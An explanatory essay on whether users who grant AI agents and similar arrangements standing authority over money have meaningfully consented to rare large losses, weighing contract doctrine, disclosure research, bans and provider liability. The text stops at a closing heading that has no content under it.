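# Authorizing an AI Agent Without Understanding the Worst Case: Consent, Limits, Defaults and Disclosure

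## Standing authority, tail risk and consent

Standing authority is permission, given once, that covers many later transactions. A household gives it to an electricity company by signing up for automatic debit. An investor gives it to a broker who may trade without calling first. By 2026 consumers could also give it to AI agents, software that chooses what to buy or trade and then places the order. Each arrangement saves the account holder from having to decide the amount, timing or item herself, but she can owe money on a transaction she never saw.

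Usually the sums are small and familiar. Trouble comes from tail risk, a small chance of a loss much larger than the usual range of outcomes. After such a loss, the company points to the permission and the customer says she never agreed to anything like this, and both can be telling the truth. Deciding how much weight to give the permission, and what limits, disclosures and defaults (settings that apply unless the user changes them) should accompany it, draws on agency law, the philosophy of consent and the psychology of rare events.

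### How one person's choices bind another

In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the US common-law rules, under which an agent can bind a principal in two main ways. An agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to act as he does. He has apparent authority when an outsider, such as a seller, reasonably believes that he may act for her and that belief traces back to something she said or did. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If a principal tells her purchasing agent to stop spending, his actual authority to buy ends as soon as he gets the message, but a supplier who has dealt with him for years and doesn't know about the change can still hold her to the next order.

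Delegated authority nearly always covers more acts than the principal's words specify. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when other services cost $100 and $75. He probably had implied authority to do so, since a reasonable person in his place could have read the instruction as allowing it. A principal who grants broad discretion is bound by reasonable uses of it, even if she comes to regret granting it. If principals could keep the bargains that turned out well and disown the rest, no third party would want to deal with an agent.

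Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed when he acted, so a rare, terrible loss does not by itself put the act outside his authority. But under the American Law Institute's rules, actual authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A buyer with orders to restock coffee at the market price, who finds that the price has risen fiftyfold overnight, should stop and call the principal. This rule protects the principal only if someone notices that circumstances have changed, and an automatic debit involves no one who could notice. An AI agent might check for such changes, depending on how its developer built it.

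The rest of agency law does not necessarily carry over to software. Desai and Riedl argue that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because it cannot consent to the relationship and does not fear the penalties that keep human agents loyal. The user's obligation must then come from other sources, chiefly contracts and payment rules, and lawyers disagree about how to read the payment rules. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, a consumer who hands over her credentials is presumed under US rules on electronic transfers to have authorized what follows, even if the agent does something she did not intend. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, treat it as unresolved whether giving an AI agent access counts as authorization.

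In practice a user authorizes an AI agent through a handful of settings, and they do different jobs:

- Connecting an account gives the software the power to act. Sometimes this step is the whole authorization: under the terms on Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, a customer of that brokerage authorizes agents to trade by creating the account.
- Funding the account determines how much money is within reach. It does not always determine how much the user can lose, since some financial products can cost more than the deposit.
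- Setting a limit restricts the amount per purchase or per month, or the kinds of purchase.
- Switching approvals on makes the agent ask before each transaction. While they stay on, the user is still choosing every purchase herself and the software only proposes.

Standing authority begins when the user turns approvals off. It is a broader grant than the familiar automatic debit. Klungness and colleagues point out that an automatic debit repeats a payment, whereas an AI agent makes decisions in pursuit of a goal. A debit for a variable electricity bill leaves only the amount open, but a shopping agent may be free to decide the amount, the seller and the product.

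Better records help up to a point. Some new payment systems attach a "mandate" to a purchase, a cryptographically signed record of the user's instructions and final approval. This record can prove what she asked for, but not what she would have said about a situation she never considered. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that follows the user's specifications and books a connecting flight that leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She never ruled out such a connection because it didn't occur to her that she had to, and most rare losses arise in the same way.

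### Usual cost, expected cost and maximum loss

An invented example shows how easily a sensible person can misjudge a tail risk. A company offers a plan that costs $12 a month less than a fixed-price rival's, but each month carries an independent 1% chance of an extra $2,000 charge.

The usual cost is what she pays in 99 months out of 100, which is $12 less than the rival's price. The expected cost is the average of all outcomes, weighted by their probability. One per cent of $2,000 is $20, so after the $12 saving she pays on average $8 a month more than on the fixed price. The maximum loss is the most the commitment can cost her, which is $1,988 for a single month.

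The expected result over four years is a loss of $384, but hardly anyone gets that result. The chance of 48 good months in a row is 0.99^48, or about 62%. The outcomes are distributed as follows:

| Bad months in four years | Share of customers | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | $576 ahead |
| One | 29.9% | $1,424 behind |
| Two | 7.1% | $3,424 behind |
| Three or more | 1.2% | $5,424 behind, or worse |

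The maximum loss over the whole period is $95,424, but that would take 48 bad months in a row. The chance of this is effectively nil, so the figure is correct but useless. It therefore makes sense to define meaningful consent as agreement by someone who understands the consequences that matter, including the worst *plausible* outcome, and who could refuse. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as plausible. One bad month clearly does, at odds of nearly one in three, but whether three bad months do, at about one in eighty, is a matter of judgement.

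Expected cost and maximum loss also measure different things, so a plan can be acceptable by one and not the other. If the chance of the charge were 0.5% a month, the customer would come out $2 a month ahead on average. The plan would be a good bet for anyone who could absorb the bad month, but a household with $800 in savings could not. This example is also easier than some cases because the size of the charge is known. Where a charge follows a market, there may be no maximum loss to disclose unless a loss cap (a rule or mechanism that stops the loss at a stated amount) creates one.

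### Why a satisfied customer proves little

After four years, most customers of this plan are $576 better off and have nothing to complain about. The company can't infer from their contentment that they knew what they were buying, because a customer who had worked out the odds of the charge, one who thought it was a one-in-a-million event and one who had never heard of it would all have had the same experience over those 48 months.

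The customer also cannot learn much from her own record. At the usual 95% confidence level, 48 clean months are compatible with a monthly risk of up to about 6%, and the plan stops being worth its price at 0.6%. To show from experience alone that the risk was below 0.6%, she would need about 500 clean months, or more than forty years.

The company is much better placed to learn the odds. With 10,000 customers whose bad months fall independently, it sees about a hundred bad months every month and knows the odds almost at once. It loses this advantage if one event, such as a market spike, hits every customer together. There is then a 62% chance that the plan runs for four years without a single bad bill, and a newcomer who asks the neighbours during that time will hear only good reports.

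People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from such experience. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews experiments that compare choices made from stated odds with choices made after sampling outcomes. Offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32, most people who read the odds take the sure loss, while most who learn the same odds by sampling take the gamble, as though the rare loss counted for less than its probability warrants. For events with a probability of 5% or lower, the average gap between the two groups' choices was 13.3 percentage points. Part of the explanation is that a small sample often contains no rare events. If a vaccine causes a seizure in two children out of 10,000, a doctor has to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one.

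The size of a loss only partly makes up for its rarity when people weigh risks. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023), students chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, the worst result anywhere in the task. Both options lost the same amount on average. In the second half of the experiment, the students took the risky option 79% of the time, compared with 91% in a group whose rare bad result was winning nothing, so the extreme loss did deter people somewhat. However, the points were worth small amounts of money, and a 10% event happens often enough to learn from. A 1% event with $2,000 at stake differs in both respects, and the experiment doesn't show what the combined effect of those differences would be.

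Hertwig and Wulff report that a warning carries more weight at the start of a series of decisions than after a run of safe experience. A notice that reaches the plan's customers in their third year, after two years of savings, is therefore likely to carry less weight than one they receive when they sign up. People who have just suffered a severe loss, on the other hand, often behave as if it were more likely than it is. An angry customer's certainty that she would never have signed is therefore weak evidence of what she understood when she signed.

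### Consent when the harm is rare

Philosophers have worked out the conditions of informed consent mostly for medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the standard case as one in which a competent person receives full disclosure, understands it and agrees voluntarily. For an ordinary adult choosing the $12 plan, competence is rarely in doubt, and voluntariness depends mainly on whether she could have chosen the fixed price instead. Disclosure and understanding are harder, because a company can disclose everything it should and still leave its customer with no idea what she faces.

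*Informed Consent*, by Millum and Bromwich, suggests a workable standard: on a charitable reading of the medical codes, it may be enough for a customer to understand the approximate size and chance of the most common and most serious harms, rather than the exact size and probability of every possible harm. For the plan, she would have to know that about one month in a hundred will cost an extra $2,000. Knowing only that "prices may vary", or only the average cost, would not be enough.

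Millum and Bromwich themselves reject that standard as a condition of valid consent. They separate disclosure from understanding. The person asking for consent must disclose what she knows, has reason to think relevant and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear, because withholding it would be a way of controlling the decision. The person giving consent needs to understand much less: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is permitting. Risks fall under the duty to disclose, but she need not understand them for her consent to be valid. Millum and Bromwich add a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise.

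Their subject is clinical research, and their argument is harder to apply to money. A patient can permit an operation without understanding the infection that may follow, because the infection is separate from the operation. But when a company debits $2,000, the harm is the debit itself, which the customer permitted. Millum and Bromwich observe that a nurse who asks to draw blood and then takes two pints cannot claim that the patient agreed, because in context the request conveyed a much smaller amount. Similarly, a request to debit a monthly bill arguably conveys a bill of roughly the normal size. The company can reply that the customer agreed to a formula, and the formula produced the $2,000. That reply seems weak if she had no idea that the formula could produce so large a bill. It is stronger for trading, where the customer permits a purchase or sale and the loss comes later, from the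 market.

There are good reasons not to adopt medical consent standards wholesale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most commercial transactions carry no legal duty to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer has understood it, and that people may reasonably prefer to skip such explanations. According to the same entry, the need for robust consent increases with an intervention's risk and impact, and bioethicists usually disapprove of general consent to whatever the doctor thinks best. Standing authority over money resembles ordinary commerce in a typical month, but the customer's single permission also covers the worst month, when it is more like a risky medical procedure.

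Three cases show how people have viewed such permissions. Griddy, a Texas electricity retailer, passed wholesale power prices through to households. Variable-rate mortgages commit borrowers to years of payments that the lender recalculates when interest rates change. Retail options trading gives small investors access to some contracts on which they can lose more than the money in their accounts. No AI agent took part in these cases, and no software chose the commitment for the customer, so they are evidence about consent to open-ended exposure, not about delegation to a machine. They still raise the question that divides the main positions, which is whether a competent adult who was free to refuse, and who accepted terms that disclosed the risk, should bear all of a rare loss for that reason alone, or only if she also had some grasp of how large it could be.

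## The view that a user's acceptance should bind

On this view, a customer should be held to her agreement because the same risk, such as the $2,000 charge in the invented electricity plan, can suit one adult and not another. She knows how much she has saved and how much she would mind a bad month, which a regulator can't know, so she should make the choice and bear any loss. Similarly, a man who puts his savings into a restaurant doesn't have to prove that he first worked out the odds of failure.

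### The duty to read

American courts mostly side with this view. Under the "duty to read", a person who signs a contract or clicks "I agree" is bound by its terms whether or not she read them. Knapp (2015), in *Is There a "Duty to Read"?*, points out that this is an odd sort of duty, because nobody can sue her for failing to perform it. It limits the excuses she can offer later. Some courts call it a "conclusive presumption" that she knew and accepted the terms, meaning they treat this as true even when it is demonstrably false. Alexi's *Is a party bound to the terms of a contract* quotes an Ontario decision that also holds people to documents they neither read nor understood, unless there was fraud or misrepresentation.

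One defence of the rule is that a company can see only what its customer does, such as clicking to accept, and relies on that when it buys power or places a trade. LexisNexis' *Drafting Blunder* traces the duty to the "objective theory" of contracts, under which each side may rely on the other's outward agreement. *Chu Pawn v. Irwin* repeats the statement in an old US Supreme Court case that "contracts would not be worth the paper on which they are written" if not having read the terms were an excuse.

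Such an excuse would quickly become unaffordable in trading. Suppose a trade is equally likely to gain or lose $1,000, so it earns nothing on average. A customer who can disown losing trades and keep the winners makes an average of $500 a trade at the broker's expense. The broker would have to charge everyone about $500 a trade to stay in business.

Knapp observes that a strict rule will sometimes wrong an honest person, and that its defenders tolerate this. They seem to believe that genuine claims are rare and that companies could not afford to make sure every contract is understood. *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski, 2002) estimates that standard forms probably account for 99% of paper contracts, so an exception for people who had not read theirs would reach most of commerce.

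Other defenders argue that the customer really has consented. Barnett (2002) argues in *Consenting to Form Contracts* that a contract rests on a person's outward intention to be legally bound, and that she can intend to be bound by a document she hasn't read. Barnes (2025) adds in *Defending Form Contract Consent* that reading standard forms is probably irrational for most consumers. Someone who signs without reading has therefore made two reasonable choices, to skip the terms and to go ahead anyway.

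A second article by Barnes, *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness* (2026), collects other situations in which contract law enforces agreements that people only partly understood. Under the rule on "conscious ignorance", for example, a person who goes ahead knowing that she lacks some piece of information cannot later plead that she was mistaken about it. This rule fits standing authority closely, because a user who lets an AI agent choose her purchases knows that she doesn't know what it will buy.

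### Who takes care if someone else pays

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. Suppose that a customer of the invented plan can halve her monthly risk of a $2,000 charge, from 1% to 0.5%, by checking prices and cutting her use on bad days, and that she would pay $5 a month to avoid this trouble. Checking saves her an average of $10 a month, so she does it. If the company starts refunding 80% of the charge, she pays only $400. Checking now saves her an average of $2 a month, so she stops. Bad months become twice as common, and the average cost of refunds rises from $8 to $16 per customer per month. The company will recover that cost from all its customers, including those who still check.

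The same reasoning applies to an AI agent. Its user takes care by setting limits, reading the activity feed and leaving approvals on, and she has less reason to do any of this if she expects a refund.

This argument is strong against full refunds but weaker against partial ones. In the example, checking remains worthwhile as long as the company refunds less than half the charge. The argument also assumes that the customer knows about the possible loss and can do something to prevent it. A customer who doesn't know that the $2,000 charge is possible won't take precautions against it, whoever pays. Even one who does know may find the loss hard to prevent. Robinhood makes users bear their agents' losses, but warns them that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

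Companies respond to incentives too. If the customer always pays, the firm that designed the price formula has little financial reason, other than the fear of losing her business, to explain the formula's worst result or build in a cap. Zacks's *The Moral Hazard of Contract Drafting* treats the party that writes a contract as, in economic terms, the agent of the party that only signs it, and therefore as a source of moral hazard too.

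### What a ban would take away

Sellers further argue that a ban also harms the people who understood the product and gained from it. In March 2021, weeks after a winter storm had left some Texas households with enormous power bills, state lawmakers introduced a bill to ban plans that charge homes the wholesale price of electricity. In a blog post, *HB16* (2021), Octopus Energy, a retailer that offered such a plan, urged customers to lobby against the bill. Households on the plan could get the same rates as commercial and industrial users, without a markup. They could do the laundry when power was cheap, and they earned money by using electricity when the wholesale price fell below zero. Shifting demand this way also relieves the grid at peak times. Griddy likewise appealed to customers with claims of savings. Octopus Energy added that wholesale plans had not caused the grid to fail, so a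 ban would remove a choice without addressing the cause of the crisis.

However, the company did not defend the plans as they stood. It called the wholesale rate the fairest one "for consumers who understand the plan", but wrote that the massive bills were the reason for price caps. It also suggested an insurance pool, funded by a surcharge of perhaps a dollar on each bill, to cover the most extreme bills, such as one for $17,000. A dollar looks too little when one storm hits every customer at once. If 10,000 customers each paid $1 a month for ten years, the pool would hold $1.2 million, enough to cover about 70 bills of $17,000.

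A cap would still let households save by moving their use to cheap hours, which was most of what Octopus Energy wanted to protect. But someone has to pay for the cap, so a capped plan will probably cost more in ordinary months. A compulsory cap would hurt the people who understand the risk, can afford it and would rather have the cheaper plan. Their complaint is legitimate, but they are probably far fewer than the households that could gain from wholesale prices.

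Robinhood argues that giving small investors access to AI agents makes finance more equal. When the brokerage let customers connect their own agents in May 2026, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, presented this as part of a mission to "democratize finance for all". In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app, and Tenev spoke of delivering tools "once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms" (firms that trade on mathematical models). By this argument, denying small investors automation protects nobody and preserves the institutions' advantage.

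Whether the argument works depends partly on who gets the tools. A Robinhood executive cited in SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents for trading* (2026) said the May launch was for technically sophisticated customers who wanted to plug in their own software. More than 150,000 customers had signed up by late September. The built-in agents are meant for millions (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). It is easier to believe that the first group understands the product and gains from it than that the second does. A built-in agent could also be safer than one a hobbyist set up at home, so wider access need not mean worse outcomes. But a hedge fund has staff to watch its positions and capital to absorb a bad week, and the software doesn't provide an ordinary investor with either.

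### A right to choose an automated proxy

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask whether a platform may stop a user from doing through software what she may do by hand. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy act in her name, using only the privileges she already has. She must be able to revoke this permission.

Zhang and Xu defend the right on economic grounds. Users and developers put work into agents that suit a particular platform. If the platform can shut the agents out afterwards, it can demand a share of the value this work created, and people who foresee this will invest less. But an unconditional right would lead developers to spend too little on safety, because they don't bear all the harm their agents may cause. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it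 is automated, but it could refuse an agent that failed to meet the standard.

The standard would become stricter as the stakes rise. Permission to compare products should not include permission to pay for them, and an irreversible financial transfer should need a separate confirmation from the user. This addresses much of the worry about open-ended authority, since it restores approvals for the most dangerous acts. It would not prevent every rare loss, because a small trade or a monthly payment can look routine when the agent makes it and prove ruinous later.

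Zhang and Xu are also writing about a contest between users and platforms for control, and a right to choose an agent does not by itself determine who pays for the agent's mistakes. Under their outline, the developer is liable for acts beyond the agent's authorized scope, and the user is liable for acts such as knowingly overriding a required warning. Neither category covers a rare loss caused by a compliant agent that stayed within its permission.

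### What the position concedes

Acceptance obtained by deception does not count. A salesman who tells a customer that her bill can never pass $300, when he knows that it can, has not secured her agreement to a bill of $2,000. In practice, courts protect customers less than this principle would. Knapp reports that most courts will hear a customer's defence that the other side tricked her about what kind of document she was signing. But if she knew that it was a contract, they routinely hold that she could not reasonably have relied on spoken assurances that the written terms contradict, so she may have to pay even though the salesman lied. Some courts refuse to let the liar benefit in this way. Knapp objects that the strict approach conflicts with its own justification, which is that a company may hold a customer to her signature because it relied on that signature in good faith. A company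 that lied to get the signature did not rely on it in good faith.

The terms must also be available, but this requirement is easy to meet because a customer needs only a meaningful opportunity to read them. *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (2019) points out that consumers have to read their contracts, while suppliers have no general duty to write readable ones.

Courts can also refuse to enforce accepted terms that are extremely unfair, usually when the customer lacked a real choice. Knapp finds in the work of Barnett and an earlier scholar, Karl Llewellyn, the idea that a signature covers only those unread terms the signer could legitimately expect, given what she knows. Public Citizen's *Ching Paper* quotes a summary of the most permissive scholarly view, that people consent to everything except the "radically unexpected". A $2,000 charge on a household electricity bill might well count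 as radically unexpected. But the company can again point to the price formula, and price is the one term that customers do look at.

Barnes makes the largest concession. In *Shifting Towards Boilerplate Regulation* (2024), he argues that legislatures should regulate objectionable terms directly, as they already do with usurious interest. So a person can believe that acceptance binds and still support a statutory loss cap. Barnes resists the claim that the customer never agreed. A court that asks whether she consented has to reconstruct, after the loss, what she understood, whereas a legislature can set the cap beforehand so that companies can build its cost into their prices.

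### Availability is not understanding

The main objection is that all this shows only that the customer could have learned about the risk. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) writes in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* that it is "no longer controversial" that most people don't read the small print. The terms can be on a website for years without the customer learning from them that a $2,000 month is possible. Barnes points to evidence that consumers think they have agreed to everything in the contract once they click, but this shows what they believe about the law and reveals little about whether they knew the risk.

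Defenders reply that people constantly consent to things they understand only in outline. A patient agrees to surgery without knowing how the anaesthetic works, and a saver buys an index fund without being able to name most of the companies in it. Barnes notes that medical law has accepted consent without full knowledge, and that the stakes there are arguably higher.

The surgical comparison is weaker than it looks, because medicine accepts consent from patients who only partly understand the risks but also imposes a stricter duty to warn than most sellers have. Anyone who relies on the comparison should arguably accept that duty too. Jackson (2021), in *Challenging the Comparison in Montgomery Between Patients and 'Consumers Exercising Choices'*, disputes the comparison from the medical side, in response to British judges who had described patients as increasingly like consumers.

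Index funds are the better example, but they show that an outline is enough when it includes the worst case. A saver who puts $5,000 into an ordinary index fund, without borrowing, can lose at most $5,000, and she can understand this without knowing anything about the companies. A customer on a wholesale electricity plan may understand just as much about how her plan works and still have no idea how large her bill could plausibly be. The conscious-ignorance rule has the same problem. It binds people who knew they were missing some information, and a customer who assumes that a bad month means double the usual bill doesn't know she is missing any.

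An AI agent can fall on either side of this line. If it may only buy shares outright with the money in a separate account, its user is in much the same position as the saver. If it may also trade products that can lose more than the deposit, "it trades for me" is still an accurate outline, but she can no longer tell from it how much she could lose.

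## The view that acceptance is not enough

Many critics of the duty to read doubt that telling that user how much she could lose would help much. Some would instead bar ordinary users from certain kinds of exposure, because most people can neither understand nor manage them. Others would leave the product on sale but make the provider responsible for losses it could foresee, because it knows the odds and can prevent or spread those losses more cheaply. A person can hold one of these views without the other. For example, someone may believe that any adult should be free to buy the invented electricity plan, with its 1% monthly chance of a $2,000 charge, and also that the company should cover the charge when it occurs.

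### Why warnings fail

A warning works only if the customer receives, reads, understands and remembers it, then uses it to make a better choice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that this hardly ever happens. If 70% of the customers who reached each step completed it, only about 17% would complete all five.

People often fail to read, understand or remember disclosures. A software company once promised $1,000 in its licence terms to a user who responded, and nobody did for four months and 3,000 downloads. A standard numeracy test asks how many heads to expect in 1,000 coin tosses, what 1% of 1,000 is, and how to write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. Among women of above-average literacy, 16% got all three right and 30% got none. A customer needs the same skills to understand "a 1% chance each month", and more to work out the chance over four years.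 Patients asked open questions about what their doctors told them get about a third of the basic information right, and they remember the expected benefits of surgery much better than its risks.

Extra effort to inform people helps less than one would hope. In one study, researchers wrote to patients about the conflicts of interest created by the way health plans pay doctors, then telephoned to quiz them and go over the material again. The patients knew much more afterwards, but most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that knowing the facts doesn't by itself give people the judgement to use them. A household signing its first variable-price electricity contract may read that prices may spike, but it can't draw on experience of past spikes as a seasoned electricity trader can.

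A warning can leave the customer worse off. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a harsh term because the seller hid it. If the seller can produce a signed form that correctly disclosed it, the customer may lose that defence even if she did not understand the term.

Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, goes too far in concluding that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *Defending Disclosure*, a reply in The Regulatory Review, objects that he and Schneider pass over many cases in which disclosure does seem to work. Kim (2014), in *Boilerplate and Consent*, describes one such case, a US safety rating for rollovers. In 2001, thirty models of sport utility vehicle received only one or two stars. By 2005 only one model rated as low as two stars, and twenty-four had four. Buyers could compare the stars at a glance, and manufacturers responded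 by building safer vehicles, so even people who ignored the ratings benefited. Most of the evidence that disclosure fails concerns long forms and complicated decisions, so it is weaker evidence about a single line such as "about one month in a hundred will cost you an extra $2,000".

The failure of warnings is not enough to justify protection. In their 2010 article, Ben-Shahar and Schneider decline to propose a replacement for mandated disclosure. Their later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), says only that policymakers will sometimes have to ask which problems need real regulation and what would help. Ben-Shahar thinks people often choose well without reading anything, by relying on advice, ratings, reputations and their own experience. This is plausible for phones and restaurants, but much less so for rare losses, because a company can build an excellent reputation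 in the years when nothing goes wrong.

### Prices that look lower than they are

In *Competition and Consumer Protection* (2011), the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill explains why competition may not protect the customer either. In his example, a product costs 6 in total, and the efficient contract splits the price into two parts, 4 and 2. A naive customer notices only the first part, so she thinks the product costs 4. If a seller moves the whole price into the second part, the product seems free to her, although she still pays 6.

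Sellers who refuse to do this may lose their customers. In his chapter of the Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Consumer Protection* (2012), Bar-Gill argues that competition pushes firms to maximize the benefit customers think they are getting, even when this reduces the benefit they actually get. In the invented market, the fixed-price rival is $8 a month cheaper on average, but it looks $12 more expensive to anyone who overlooks the rare charge. If the rival advertised the danger, it would pay for the campaign alone while every other fixed-price company shared the benefit, so it may decide that launching a risky plan of its own is easier.

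This weakens the claim that a customer's choice reveals what she wants. She may have chosen the plan because the company designed its price around her mistake. The company need not be dishonest, since one that merely copies whatever sells best will end up with the same contract.

Bar-Gill favours better disclosure over bans. A phone company, for example, could tell a customer what her service will cost in a year, given how she uses it. An annual total works for a phone bill, but for the electricity plan it would show an average of $96 more than the fixed price, and no customer ever gets that average result. His other proposal, giving detailed data to an expert intermediary who can advise the customer, suits the electricity plan better. An AI agent could be that intermediary and use the price formula to calculate the bill for a bad month before its user signs. Its advice would be doubtful,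 though, if the company that built it also earned money from the sale.

### Closing some exposure to ordinary users

Supporters of a ban argue that no workable warning would fix these failures, and that the harm to people who misunderstand the product outweighs the loss to those who understand it and want it.

Margaret Jane Radin, a law professor, argues that people do not agree to the fine print in standard-form contracts at all. In *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, a critical review of her 2013 book, Ben-Shahar (2014) explains that Radin would void such terms, restore the ordinary legal rules in their place and let customers sue firms for the "intentional deprivation of basic legal rights".

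Radin (2016), in *Taking Notice Seriously*, assumes for the sake of argument that notice can create a contract and asks when a person has really received notice. She points out that borrowers easily understand the low payments in the first years of a mortgage but not the balloon payment, a large sum due much later. She argues that a company should not be able to claim that it notified customers of something if it knows or should know that they will not take it in. By this reasoning, the usual defence of the duty to read counts against a company whose files are full of complaints from astonished customers, because it has little reason to think that new customers are accepting a $2,000 month.

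Radin also holds that some rights should not be for sale, however good the consent. In *An Analytical Framework for Legal Evaluation of Boilerplate*, Radin (2013) asks judges to consider the nature of the right, the quality of the consent and how widely firms are stripping customers of that right. One sign that a right should not be for sale is that people don't notice it when they decide, and they often don't notice unlimited exposure to loss. Her central examples, however, are rights such as access to a court, which she thinks a whole society needs, whereas a $2,000 charge falls mainly on the household that signed. Her theory therefore supports protecting a customer's right to challenge the charge more directly than it supports banning the plan.

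Kim asks more broadly whether there are things a civilized society should not let consumers consent to. She leaves the question open in her 2014 essay because she thinks answering it requires a better account of consent. In her later book, *Consentability* (2019), she adds that biases do more damage when time passes between agreeing to an act and the act itself. Standing authority creates such a gap, since a customer may sign in her first week and suffer the bad month in her fourth year. In one chapter, *A Consentability Framework*, Kim (2019) argues that the state should use autonomy to decide when to prevent consent, because the purpose of consent is to protect autonomy. By that standard, a ban is easiest to defend where one decision could rule out many later ones, as a bill larger than a family's savings might.

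Opponents call this paternalism. Ben-Shahar considers the freedom not to think about contract terms valuable in itself, and says that making people pay more for a protection unless they are sophisticated enough to waive it would leave most of them feeling less autonomous. He points to the crowds who queued in the rain for a new iPhone, knowing that it came with harsh fine print. Kim replies that the queue shows only that people like the phone, since hardly any have read the contract. She seems right, but it doesn't follow that they would want the state to choose for them. Maurice Stucke, another contributor to the Swedish Competition Authority's volume, warns that far-reaching intervention can breed "learned helplessness" and that the officials who design it have their own biases.

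The objection about loss of access is harder to answer, because a ban takes the product away from people who understood it. Texas accepted that loss in 2021, when it barred retailers from selling households electricity plans tied to the wholesale price. A narrower ban would cover only the uncapped version, or would exempt customers who show that they understand the plan. Radin agrees that such people exist. Diabetics read food labels closely, and seasoned investors can weigh terms that would confuse a beginner. But an entry test can establish only that customers understand the risk, and those who pass may still be asleep and unable to respond when the price jumps.

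### Making the provider answer for foreseeable loss

If the provider has to pay for the worst outcomes, the product can stay on the market. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi worked out this reasoning for accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where he argued that the law should try to minimize the harm accidents do plus what people spend on avoiding them. A good way to do so is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at least expense, even if that party did nothing wrong.

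Recall that a customer of the invented plan can halve her risk for $5 a month in trouble. Suppose that the company can also halve it, for $3 a month, with a device that postpones her heaviest use whenever the price jumps. If the two precautions work independently, the monthly averages for each customer are:

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20 | $20 |
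| Customer only | $5 | $10 | $15 |
| Company only | $3 | $10 | $13 |
| Both | $8 | $5 | $13 |

While the customer bears the charge, the company has little direct reason to spend the $3 on the device. If the company bears the charge, the device saves it $10 a month, so it will install one. The objection that refunds make customers careless is also weaker on these figures. Once the device is in place, the customer's checking saves $5 and costs $5, so nothing is lost if a full refund leads her to stop. The objection is stronger when her own care takes little effort. If she could achieve the same saving by pressing a button on her phone, at $1 a month in trouble, the best result would need both parties to act, and she should bear enough of the loss to make pressing it worthwhile.

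Foresight matters as well as cost. A company cannot know which month will be bad, but it wrote the price formula and can calculate the result if prices rise to a given level. The UK's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, rests on a similar idea. US ability-to-repay rules for mortgages fall between a ban and provider responsibility, because lenders may make a loan only after checking that the borrower can afford it.

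The provider can also spread losses that nobody can prevent. If it has 10,000 customers and collects $20 a month from each, it can cover a $2,000 loss for each of the hundred customers who usually have a bad month. But if one event hits everyone, the provider owes $20 million, which would take more than eight years to collect at that rate. Without insurance or large reserves, it would fail, and its customers would bear the losses themselves.

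#### Higher prices and careless users

Ben-Shahar's main reply is that customers pay for their own protection. If the electricity company covered every bad month and installed the device, its costs would rise by $13 per customer, and it would have to charge $1 a month more than the fixed-price rival. The plan would lose its appeal, because the discount existed only as long as customers carried the risk. This result counts against the plan as much as against the protection, but a customer who enjoys watching prices would lose something. She came out $2 a month ahead on average by halving the risk herself, and now she would be $1 behind.

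Kim answers that there is no evidence that firms pass the savings from harsh terms on to customers. In the Swedish Competition Authority's volume, the economist Paul Heidhues and two co-authors offer a theoretical reason why they may not. Competition could return the profit from hidden charges to customers through lower initial prices, but a firm that pays people to sign up will attract some who take the money and never use the service. That limits how far the initial price can fall, and the firm keeps the rest of the profit. The argument matters little for the electricity plan, whose monthly price is well above zero, and more for a trading app that already charges no commission and has little left to cut.

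Careful customers may also pay for careless ones. Ben-Shahar adds that mandatory rights tend to favour the rich, who have more to lose and are better at pursuing a claim. Both effects depend on how the protection works. If the company refunds the excess automatically, nobody has to pursue a claim, and a limit on each household's bill may be worth most to a family that could not otherwise pay. In the same volume, Mark Armstrong argues that rules shielding people from the highest prices also give them less reason to shop around, which weakens competition and can raise the average price.

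Ben-Shahar, who calls himself an apologist for fine print, concedes that hidden and deferred charges of the kind Bar-Gill describes do harm, because they disrupt competition and fall hardest on the least sophisticated. He suggests that fellow apologists consider Radin's liability scheme as one possible response. His objections therefore apply more strongly to rules that require court access or generous warranties than to a rule about surprise charges.

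### Permission given once to software that keeps choosing

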